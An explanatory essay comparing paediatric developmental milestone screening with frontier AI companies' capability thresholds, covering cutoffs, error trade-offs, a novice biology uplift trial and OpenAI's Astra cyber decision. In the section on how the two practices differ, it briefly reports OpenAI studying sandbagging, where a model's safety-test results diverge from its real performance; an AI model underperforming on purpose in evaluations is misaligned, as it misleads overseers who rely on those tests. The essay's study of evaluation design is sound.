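# What developmental milestone research teaches about setting capability thresholds for AI

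## Developmental milestones and AI capability thresholds

A developmental milestone is an observable behaviour, such as walking alone, that a stated share of children show by a stated age. Parents and paediatricians check a child against lists of milestones to notice early when development may be going wrong. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Companies that build the most advanced AI models have published such thresholds since 2023 and test new models to see whether any has reached one.

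Developmental researchers have argued for about a century over where to put the cutoff, whose children should set the norm, what a failed item shows, and how well an early score predicts later ability. AI developers now face similar questions, with less data and far less time. This parallel is inferred from how the two practices work. Neither field has established it, and in places it does not hold.

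### From Gesell's norms to the modern check-up

Arnold Gesell, a psychologist and physician, ran a child-development clinic at Yale University. In the 1920s he and his colleagues watched babies and small children of set ages attempt set tasks, such as picking up a small pellet or building a tower of cubes, and recorded the age at which each behaviour usually appeared. He published the results in *The Mental Growth of the Pre-School Child* (1925). Gesell thought that biological maturation largely fixed the sequence of growth, so an examiner could learn something about the state of a child's nervous system from the child's place in that sequence. The children he studied came mostly from around New Haven, Connecticut, and later critics objected that this sample was too narrow.

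Other researchers kept many of his tasks and improved the measurement. Nancy Bayley, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began a study in 1928 that followed a group of infants from birth, and she published the Bayley Scales of Infant Development in 1969. A trained examiner gives the Bayley items to one child at a time and converts the result into a standard score. The score is essentially 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations the child is above or below the average for their age. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and only about 2% of children score lower.

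The Bayley takes too long to give to every child. In 1967, William Frankenburg and Josiah Dodds published a quicker test, the Denver Developmental Screening Test, after trying its items on about a thousand Colorado children. The form shows each item as a bar along a scale of ages, with marks at the ages when 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the children passed. The examiner draws a vertical line at the child's age. If an item's whole bar lies to the left of the line, more than 90% of children that age can do it, and the examiner records a delay on that item if the child fails it.

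American practice still divides the work between a quick test and a slow one, with a third layer, surveillance, beneath them. At every routine check-up, the clinician takes a developmental history and asks what worries the parents, and since 2004 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has supplied free milestone checklists to help (Zubler and Whitaker, 2022, *CDC's Revised Developmental Milestone Checklists*). The CDC now lists each behaviour at the age by which it expects at least 75% of children to show it.

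Screening uses a short, validated questionnaire or test. It is recommended for all children at 9, 18 and 30 months, with a separate autism screen at 18 and 24 months. A clinician can add a screen whenever surveillance turns up a concern. The last step, for some children, is a diagnostic evaluation. Specialists examine the child at length, often with an instrument like the Bayley, and decide whether the child has a delay or disability and what help to offer.

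Milestone checklists are part of developmental surveillance. A missed item is a reason to screen the child or refer the family, but it does not by itself show that the child has a disability. Surveillance is combined with screening and referral because developmental disabilities are common and easy to overlook. Zubler and Whitaker report that about 1 in 6 children have one, and many of these children go unidentified in the early years, when help may do the most good.

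### What a capability threshold is

In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a published safety policy for advanced AI. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, and nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds. The thresholds most often concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

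OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has perhaps the plainest definition of capability thresholds. They describe "things an AI system might be able to help someone do", or might do on its own, that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area it tracks. As *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, a model at the High level could make known routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the Critical level could open up routes that have never existed before. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the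 Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but it still applied these definitions in September, when its *Path to Astra* identified the first model to reach the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bases its "critical capability levels" on the severe harm a model could cause. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause such harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026 it added a lower class of "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. It also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to be triggered before a model reaches that level.

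Under earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic undertook not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Since version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has listed two responses beside each threshold: what Anthropic plans to do itself, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone, because if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, for instance if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. One of the policy's four thresholds depends on use as well as ability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company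 could cross it by giving an existing model more to do.

The table below compares the three companies' thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The details of Google's levels, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, come from *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

| Line | What the model can do | What the company does then |
|---|---|---|
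| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Adds safeguards against misuse before external release, and tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
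| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintains or improves its existing filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers on early detection |
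| Google, critical level | Gives actors with low to medium resources help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external release, with a written safety case |
| Google, tracked level | Gives the same actors help with attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | Applies the same process in proportion |

Two other kinds of threshold are easy to confuse with these. One is the compute threshold, which is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check this number, but it is a poor guide to danger. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large developers support, points out that better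 algorithms can make a small model dangerous, while a large one may have only harmless abilities. It recommends using compute as a first filter at most.

A risk threshold directly limits how much risk of harm is acceptable. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the general form: an AI system may add at most *Y* percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size *X*. Aviation regulators can set similar limits on catastrophic failures per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail. Nobody has such records for advanced AI. The paper therefore recommends that companies choose risk thresholds on principle, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. On this account, capability thresholds are a compromise because they are more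 closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are and easier to measure than risk thresholds.

### The shared structure

A paediatrician cannot inspect a toddler's language ability directly, and an AI company cannot responsibly let volunteers build a weapon to see whether its model helps. Both instead score a short list of observable tasks, treat the results as evidence of the ability they care about, set a threshold, and decide beforehand what to do when a case crosses it. According to METR, Anthropic ran three such tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. It measured uplift (how much better people do at a task with the model than without it) among novices, tested how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. These tests sample behaviour that should accompany the feared event, someone building a weapon with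 the model's help.

Google also assesses models in stages, much as a worrying developmental screen leads to a full evaluation. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed.

AI capability thresholds, though, are less closely tied to their tests than developmental milestones are. "Walks alone" is both the entry on the checklist and what the examiner sees. No evaluation directly tests the capabilities described in Anthropic's table, so testers run proxies and then have to argue from the results to the written description. In 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its evaluations in advance, reasoning that predefined tests may miss new risks or prove too conservative, and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum still lists how to determine that a model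 has crossed a threshold as an open question. In this respect, a capability threshold is closer to a diagnosis than to a milestone, since it describes a condition and leaves the choice of tests to the examiner.

### Where the two practices differ

Paediatricians worry when a skill is absent, whereas AI developers worry when one is present, so a poor performance has the opposite meaning. If a tired two-year-old refuses to stack blocks, the result is usually an unnecessary screen. If a model does badly because its testers wrote clumsy prompts or gave it the wrong tools, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Google accepts the risk of any model that its assessment places below every level, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to serious harm. A low score therefore counts as grounds for release, and the soundness of that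 decision depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that bring out the best a model can do on a test. OpenAI also studies what it calls sandbagging, where a model's results on safety tests diverge from its performance under real conditions, whereas paediatricians seldom have to consider whether a baby is hiding a skill.

Milestones are norm-referenced, meaning that the examiner scores a child by comparison with a chosen group of children. In 1963, the psychologist Robert Glaser contrasted this with criterion-referenced measurement, which scores a person by whether they can do a described task, such as passing a driving test, regardless of how others perform. A single milestone looks like a criterion because the child either walks or does not, but whether there is cause for concern depends on the child's age, and the age used as the threshold comes from data on other children.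 If all children began to walk two months later, the norm would also be two months later.

Capability thresholds are mostly criteria that a model meets or fails regardless of how other models perform. A model that could help a novice make a weapon would cross the threshold even if every other model could do the same. Several thresholds do include a comparison, but with a fixed point in the past or with human workers, not with other models. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with weapons to what the tools of 2021 could provide. Its High level for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI calls a "milestone", is an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024.

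One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to reach twice its earlier rate, or for the company to expect that it will, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling is a steep requirement because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double the rate brings two years of progress and multiplies it by 81.

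Norms also require a population. Frankenburg and Dodds could find a thousand children in one city and assume that next year's two-year-olds would grow much as this year's had. AI developers each have only a handful of models, and they change the design, training and tools between tests. Google has to decide whether each later version of a model has changed enough in its abilities to need another full assessment. Growth charts involve no such decision because they follow the same child over time.

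AI capability frameworks change nearly as fast as the models they assess. The Denver test went 25 years before its major revision in 1992, whereas Google has published four editions of its framework in 23 months, by Rijo's count. In February 2026 Anthropic set its research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July it had revised that definition twice, conceding in the second revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In November the company declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A paediatrician may well expect a crawling baby to walk by spring, but records the milestone only once the baby walks.

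## Where to put the cutoff, and which errors follow

A baby who is not yet walking at 15 months may only be a little slower than average. In the data behind *Child development with the D-score*, half of the babies walked alone by 64 weeks, just under 15 months, and 90% by 71 weeks. A doctor who starts to worry at 64 weeks will worry about half of the children, while waiting until 71 weeks reduces that to one in ten but delays the concern by seven weeks.

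Test makers differ on what share of children should pass a milestone by the age they set for it. The Denver test uses 90%, and *Standardization of a Developmental Milestone Scale Using Data From Children in Israel* uses 95%. The CDC chose 75% when it revised its free checklists in 2022. Paediatricians and speech-language pathologists soon disagreed about whether that choice would get children help earlier or later.

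### The 2022 revision

The CDC adapted its original milestones from a parenting handbook that, like most milestone lists, gave no sources. It later funded the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) to bring together eight experts, including paediatricians, psychologists and a professor of special education. *Evidence-Informed Milestones for Developmental Surveillance Tools*, by Zubler, Wiggins and colleagues, reports that the group met from January to September 2019 and admitted a milestone only if all eight members agreed. The group finished meeting before the pandemic, which counts against the suspicion, reported in Disability Scoop's *Changes To CDC's Developmental Milestone Checklists Met With Skepticism* (2022), that the CDC had lowered its standards to allow for masks and isolation.

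The experts first agreed on 11 criteria. One was that each milestone should be placed at an age when at least 75% of children would show it. Another was to drop the separate "warning signs" on the old lists, because missing a 75% milestone should prompt the same response as a warning sign. Three covered wording. Milestones should describe behaviour that families of any background can easily observe, let parents answer "yes", "not yet" or "not sure", and use plain language without vague terms such as "may" or "begins". Three more covered the arrangement of the lists, which should group items by area of development, show skills progressing with age where possible, and never repeat an item. The last three called for open-ended questions, tips on helping a child develop, and advice on acting early.

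The old set had 216 milestones on 10 checklists. The new set has 159 on 12, because the group added checklists for the visits at 15 and 30 months. The experts dropped 122 of the old milestones, 25 of them duplicates, kept 94 and added 65. The average checklist shrank from 22 milestones to 13. Of the 94 they kept, 21 moved to an older age and 10 to a younger one.

The cutoff moved from 50% to 75%, but two-thirds of the surviving milestones stayed at the same age, so in the experts' judgement they already met the new standard. The evidence was uneven. The group had normative data for 127 of the 159 milestones, meaning published figures on when children in some population show the behaviour. For the other 32 it relied on existing tests and clinical opinion. Social and cognitive milestones had the least data.

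The main reason for the change was to discourage waiting. In CDC focus groups, parents of children with disabilities said that professionals had told them to wait because children develop differently. That advice is easy to give when the list uses average ages, since half of all children miss any given item by the listed age. The experts also considered using the ages at which 85% or 90% of children succeed, but thought too many children at risk would then miss the chance of an extra screen.

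In practice, the cutoff can end up close to the one Zubler and colleagues rejected, because 75% is a minimum and checklists exist only for the ages of routine visits. In their example, a skill that 50% of children have at 11 months and 90% have at 16 months goes on the 15-month checklist. If the ages at which children gain the skill follow a bell curve, 75% have it by about 13 and a half months, and about 85% have it by 15 months.

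### The dispute over referrals

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) had no part in the revision. Within weeks of publication, ASHA (2022) complained to the CDC of "inconsistencies" and urged it to use the expertise of speech-language pathologists. After meeting both the CDC and the AAP, ASHA still feared that some changes would "slow and/or inhibit referrals" for early intervention, the help that American states provide to children under three with delays. Children who had not begun to talk used to miss a milestone at 12 months, and now they miss it at 15. The CDC also moved the age for saying 50 words from 24 months to 30, whereas ASHA's own checklist puts it between 19 and 24 months, as Sentara's *CDC speech therapy guidelines have changed* points out. (The removal of crawling drew a separate protest from physical therapists.)

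The CDC replied that the lists were communication tools for parents and doctors and did not affect which children qualify for services. Jennifer Zubler, who led the revision, said in Contemporary Pediatrics that the milestones "are not guidelines or standards and never have been". Universal screening would continue at the recommended ages whatever the checklists contained. Paul Lipkin, who co-wrote the revision, predicted that referrals would rise, because the old lists had encouraged families and clinicians to wait. *No More Watchful Waiting for Developmental Delays*, from the children's hospital research group PolicyLab, made the same case.

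Each side focused on one of the two factors that determine how many referrals an item produces. Referrals equal the number of children who miss the item multiplied by the share of those misses that someone acts on. Suppose 1,000 children face an item that 50% of them pass, and clinicians act on one miss in ten. Then 500 children miss it and 50 go on to further screening. If 75% pass, only 250 miss it, so clinicians must act on one miss in five to send on the same 50. Lipkin expected clinicians to take a miss more seriously once most of a child's peers had the skill. ASHA was concerned with the children who would no longer miss any item at the earlier age. Even if Lipkin is right about the total, a child whose only sign is late talking may reach a specialist three months later than before.

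The 50-word item has drawn the most specific criticism. Providello, Carrilho and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical repertoire of 24 and 30-month-old children speaking Brazilian portuguese*, reviewed the sources the experts had cited for it and argued that those sources do not support the later age. They then asked the parents of 30 Brazilian children to mark the words each child used. The median was 283 words at 24 months and 401 at 30 months. The sample was small, and it favoured high counts because the researchers excluded children with signs of a developmental disorder and 80% of the mothers had higher education. A median also doesn't show how many words the slowest quarter of children use, which is what determines a 75% milestone. Even so, 283 is far above 50. The CDC's rule permits placing an item late, because an item that 95% of children can manage at 30 months also satisfies "75% or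 more".

Later data have not settled who was right. *Childhood Speech Delay Rates Have Not Fallen After Post-Pandemic Surge* (Bartelt, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) covers the records of 1.34 million children who turned two between 2018 and 2024. The share with a speech-delay diagnosis rose fastest between 2020 and 2021, before the revision, and then held at 16–17% in 2023 and 2024. These figures show no sign of the drop ASHA feared or the rise Lipkin expected. But the study counted diagnoses, not referrals, and it stopped counting at each child's second birthday, so it would barely detect the effect of moving an item from 24 months to 30.

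Other figures are even harder to interpret. Most of the roughly 1,000 clinicians polled for ASHA's *Poll Shows Increases in Hearing, Speech, and Language Referrals* (2023) had seen referrals rise over two years, but many reported backlogs from the pandemic. The Council for Exceptional Children's *Analysis of 2024 IDEA Data Shows Increase in Students Served* (2026) reports that the number of infants and toddlers receiving early intervention fell by 1% between 2023 and 2024, to 458,920. In Virginia, the number grew by more than 5% in the year to December 2023, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Report on Part C Early Intervention System, FY 2024* (2024). None of these figures separates the effect of the revision from that of the pandemic, and nobody appears to have published a study that does. Zubler and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether such checklists lead to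 appropriate screening.

The checklists remain in use, and the CDC last reviewed *Milestones by 6 Months* (2025) in May 2026. Their benefit depends on whether screening follows. Carr (2026) reports in *Most kids miss recommended screening for autism, speech delays* that screening is still patchy 25 years after the AAP first recommended it.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose 1,000 children take a screening test and 150 of them (15%) have a delay. That rate is the upper end of the 12–15% that *Prevalence and Variation of Developmental Screening and Surveillance in Early Childhood* gives for American children. To know which children really have a delay, researchers need a reference standard, a slower and more trusted assessment that they can check the screening test against.

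Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. If it is 80%, the test flags 120 of the 150 children with a delay and misses 30. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test leaves unflagged. If that is also 80%, the test passes 680 of the 850 children without a delay and wrongly flags the other 170.

Neither figure tells a worried parent how likely it is that a flagged child has a delay. That is the positive predictive value. The test has flagged 290 children, of whom 120 have a delay, so the chance is 120/290, or 41%. The negative predictive value is the chance that an unflagged child is free of a delay, here 680/710, or 96%. Both depend on how common the condition is as well as on the test:

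positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

These measures are easy to mix up, and the checklist dispute includes an example. In *Speech, Language, and Feeding of Children Birth to 5 Years Old*, McNeilly, writing as a senior ASHA officer, cites a toddler checklist with low sensitivity and concludes that a positive result cannot accurately identify the children who will later receive a diagnosis. Low sensitivity means that many children who were later diagnosed had passed the checklist. Whether to trust a positive result depends on its predictive value.

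The 80% figures are close to some published ones. *Clinical utility and psychometric properties of tools for early detection* cites a pooled sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 81% for the Ages & Stages Questionnaires (ASQ), a widely used set of questions for parents. *Screening for developmental delay at 18 months using the Infant Toddler Checklist* notes that such averages combine children of very different ages and risks, and different reference standards. It cites two studies that compared the ASQ with the Bayley scales in ordinary clinics or communities and found sensitivities of only 35% and 41%. The table applies these figures to 1,000 children. Its last row applies the 80% test to a rare condition.

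| Test and prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Chance that a flagged child has a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80%; 15% have a delay | 120 | 30 | 170 | 41% |
| Sensitivity 41%, specificity 82%; 15% have a delay | 62 | 88 | 153 | 29% |
| Sensitivity 35%, specificity 89%; 15% have a delay | 53 | 97 | 94 | 36% |
| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80%; 1% have a delay | 8 | 2 | 198 | 4% |

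Moving the cutoff on a given test reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Clinics sometimes add a borderline range so that the result isn't just pass or fail. Among the 7,101 ASQ screens in *Standardizing and Improving Primary Care-Based Electronic Developmental Screening for Young Children*, 17.6% fell below the cutoff and another 19.4% were borderline. A clinic that followed up both groups would see about twice as many children as one that followed up only the first.

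A second test can also reduce false alarms. If the 290 flagged children took another equally accurate test, and its errors were independent of the first test's, 130 would fail again. Of these, 96, or 74%, would have a delay. But the second test would miss 24 more children with a delay.

A single milestone is a crude screening test, and the share of children who pass it limits how well it can work. Suppose again that 15% of children have a delay. Half of all children miss a 50% item, so even if every child with a delay is among them, at most 30% of those who miss it have one. For a 75% item, the maximum is 60%. Only 10% of children miss a 90% item, so it can identify at most two-thirds of the children with delays. The CDC's experts described this trade-off without numbers when they presented 75% as a balance.

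### Why long checklists raise alarms

Zubler and Whitaker advise clinicians to consider a screen after any one missed milestone. Taken literally, this would send most children for screening. Suppose a checklist has ten items, 75% of children pass each one, and the results are independent across items. Only about 6% of children (0.75¹⁰) would pass all ten. With 13 items, the average on the revised lists, about 2% would pass them all.

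Real items are correlated, which reduces the problem. A child who is behind on one language item is likely to be behind on the next, so the misses cluster in fewer children. At the extreme, the same quarter of children would miss every item and the other 75% would pass all ten. Real items fall between that extreme and independence. In a standard statistical model where one general level of development influences every item, and the underlying abilities have a correlation of 0.5, about 31% of children pass all ten. Placing items at a later age, when 90% of children pass each one, also helps, but even then only 35% would pass all ten if the items were independent.

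One alternative is to count misses. Children with developmental disabilities are typically late on several milestones at several ages, Lipkin said in Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Developmental Milestones For Young Kids*. He advised parents to seek a professional opinion when the delay is consistent, which is a stricter trigger than a single missed item. In *Pediatrician and parental evaluation of child neurodevelopment at 2 years of age*, Italian paediatricians used the CDC's two-year checklist with some extra questions and flagged a toddler only after eight or more failures. The researchers chose that number to pick out roughly the most delayed 5%. How many children a checklist flags depends at least as much on how clinicians count the misses as on the percentage behind each item.

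### What each error costs

Let *p* be the probability that a child has a delay, given everything the clinician knows. Let C_FP be the cost of acting when there is no delay, such as a wasted appointment and a frightened family. Let C_FN be the cost of failing to act when there is one, mainly the loss of early help. If the clinician acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If the clinician waits, it is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper course when

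(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a delay is as harmful as raising a false alarm, the clinician should act when a delay is more likely than not. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a probability of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinician should refer any child whose chance of a delay is above 5%. Each of the 1,000 children has a 15% chance before the test, so a clinician with no test should refer all of them. After the test, the chance is 41% for the 290 flagged children and about 4% for the 710 unflagged ones, so the test's only effect on the decision is to spare those 710 a referral. The test can change a decision only if a miss is between about 1.4 and 23 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range the clinician should refer no one, and above it the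 clinician should refer everyone.

The rule applies to whatever step comes next. A short questionnaire is a small burden, so a clinician can reasonably ask for one at a low probability, while a long diagnostic evaluation needs stronger grounds. C_FN should include only the harm that acting now would prevent. That harm is small if the child will be back in three months and help works nearly as well then, but large if the clinic has a year-long waiting list.

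Few of these consequences are known precisely. Randomised trials have found that standardised screening speeds up diagnosis, referral and early intervention, according to *Prevalence and Variation of Developmental Screening and Surveillance in Early Childhood*. But for speech and language delay, *The Relationship Between the Survey of Well-being of Young Children* (2026) notes that a report for the US Preventive Services Task Force, which evaluates preventive care, suggests there is too little evidence for this approach. The CDC's experts put no numbers on the two errors when they chose 75%. Even if they and ASHA had agreed on every fact about when children learn to talk, they could have chosen different cutoffs because they weighed a late referral differently.

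### The same rule on an AI threshold

Whether a model has reached OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is a question of fact, but how sure the company should be before it adds safeguards also depends on the consequences of being wrong.

An example with invented figures shows how much the cutoff depends on the expected cost of a miss. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 billion in delay and lost sales, and that a model with the capability, released without safeguards, has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Suppose also that safeguards would prevent that damage. The expected cost of a miss is then $5 billion, and the company should apply safeguards once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the cutoff drops to about 2%, even though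 the model and the test results are the same. A company that publishes only a description of the capability therefore leaves out the probability at which it will act. Anthropic's demand for an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold implies that this probability is low.

The rule also explains why a developer might set thresholds in stages. The closer assessment that follows one of Google's alert thresholds costs far less than holding back a product, so the company can tolerate many false alarms at that stage, as a paediatrician can with a questionnaire. A developer that runs many tests also faces the multiple-item problem. If each of ten independent tests gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless models, and the developer treats any alarm as a crossing, it will wrongly conclude that about 40% of harmless models have crossed the threshold.

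Paediatric researchers can give thousands of children both the quick test and the slow one and count the errors. AI developers can't fill in the table above this way, because they have too few models and no reference standard they could responsibly use. Dangerous abilities also become more common as models improve, so a pass becomes less reassuring even if the test stays equally accurate. Suppose an AI test has 80% sensitivity and specificity. If 15% of new models have a dangerous ability, a model that passes still has a 4% chance of having it. If half of new models have the ability, that chance is 20%.

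With AI, the two errors also harm different people. When a child is screened, much of the harm from either error falls on the child and the family. A false alarm about an AI model hurts the company, which loses sales and perhaps falls behind a rival, while a miss would mostly harm strangers. A company that counted only its own losses would wait for stronger evidence than the public would want. If companies published the risk thresholds behind their capability thresholds, outsiders could see how much weight each company had given to harm to them, and object if they thought it was too little.

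## Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

The two results of a screening test are rarely equally informative. The 80% test from the previous section comes close to ruling a delay out but cannot rule one in. An unflagged child's chance of having a delay falls from 15% to about 4%, and most clinicians would send that child home. A flagged child's chance rises to 41%, which is still below 50%.

How far each result should move a clinician depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Statisticians combine the two in a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that a child has a delay:

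odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a flagged child and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for an unflagged child. The table applies both formulas to three invented tests in a population where 15% of children have a delay.

| Test | Chance of a delay if flagged | Chance of a delay if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 98%, specificity 50% | 26% | 0.7% |
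| Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | 41% | 4% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 98% | 82% | 8% |

A very sensitive test is good for ruling a condition out because it misses almost no true cases, while a very specific test is good for ruling one in because it flags almost no one without the condition. Doctors therefore tend to give everyone a cheap, sensitive screening test first, then give those it flags the slower, more specific reference standard. To measure the screening test's accuracy, researchers also have to give the reference standard to some unflagged children, or they won't find the delays it missed.

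With AI models, good performance is the cause for concern, so a sensitive test of dangerous biological ability is an easy one, such as a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions that any model able to guide a weapon-maker should get right. If a model can't answer them even when testers have elicited its best performance, it probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that answers them all may or may not be dangerous.

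### Biology after the quick tests

Until about 2025, models did worse than experts on the quick biology tests, and companies cited this to help rule out risk. Then OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

Anthropic described this problem in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, though passing them did not show that the risk was high. Slower studies might answer the question, but developers would have stronger models by the time the studies finished. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, notes that Anthropic expected companies to spend a significant amount of time in this "zone of ambiguity".

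The largest of these slower studies ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each participant attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received written protocols or technical instruction, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

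Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked at a higher rate. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit.

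### What the null result can exclude

The trial excludes some large effects. A rough calculation from the counts puts the change in the completion rate between a loss of 10 percentage points and a gain of 7. Hong and colleagues had planned for a gain of about 22 points, from 18.8% to 40.4%, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted a gain of 15. The trial rules out both gains for these participants and these models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters in a separate survey associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is also well outside the interval.

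So few people completed the core tasks in either group that AI could have doubled their chances without the trial showing it. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. This figure is the trial's statistical power, which is essentially its sensitivity to an effect of that size. Although the trial was slow and careful, its sensitivity was about as low as the poorest results for the parent questionnaires in the previous section.

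The result also applies only to novices. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more and arrives sooner. METR accepts that the trial directly tested one route to harm, and warns that studies of expert teams will be much harder because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Even for novices, the setting makes a large difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts, on computer-based biology tasks.

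Participants may not have got the most out of the models either. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is better evidence of what an untrained person could do in mid-2025 than of what a determined group could do with the same models after months of practice.

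The models have also changed. METR counts four frontier models launched during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session. A child who waits six months for a full evaluation is still the same child, but an AI company has usually moved on to a different model by then.

METR suggests running such trials perhaps twice a year to check the quick tests, which companies would still use for each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, so finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. But the plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so a trial six months later would be too late for a model that people have already been able to download.

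### OpenAI's two decisions on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

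OpenAI had only a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, but it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Under the rule from the previous section, a company should act this way when a miss would be far worse than a false alarm.

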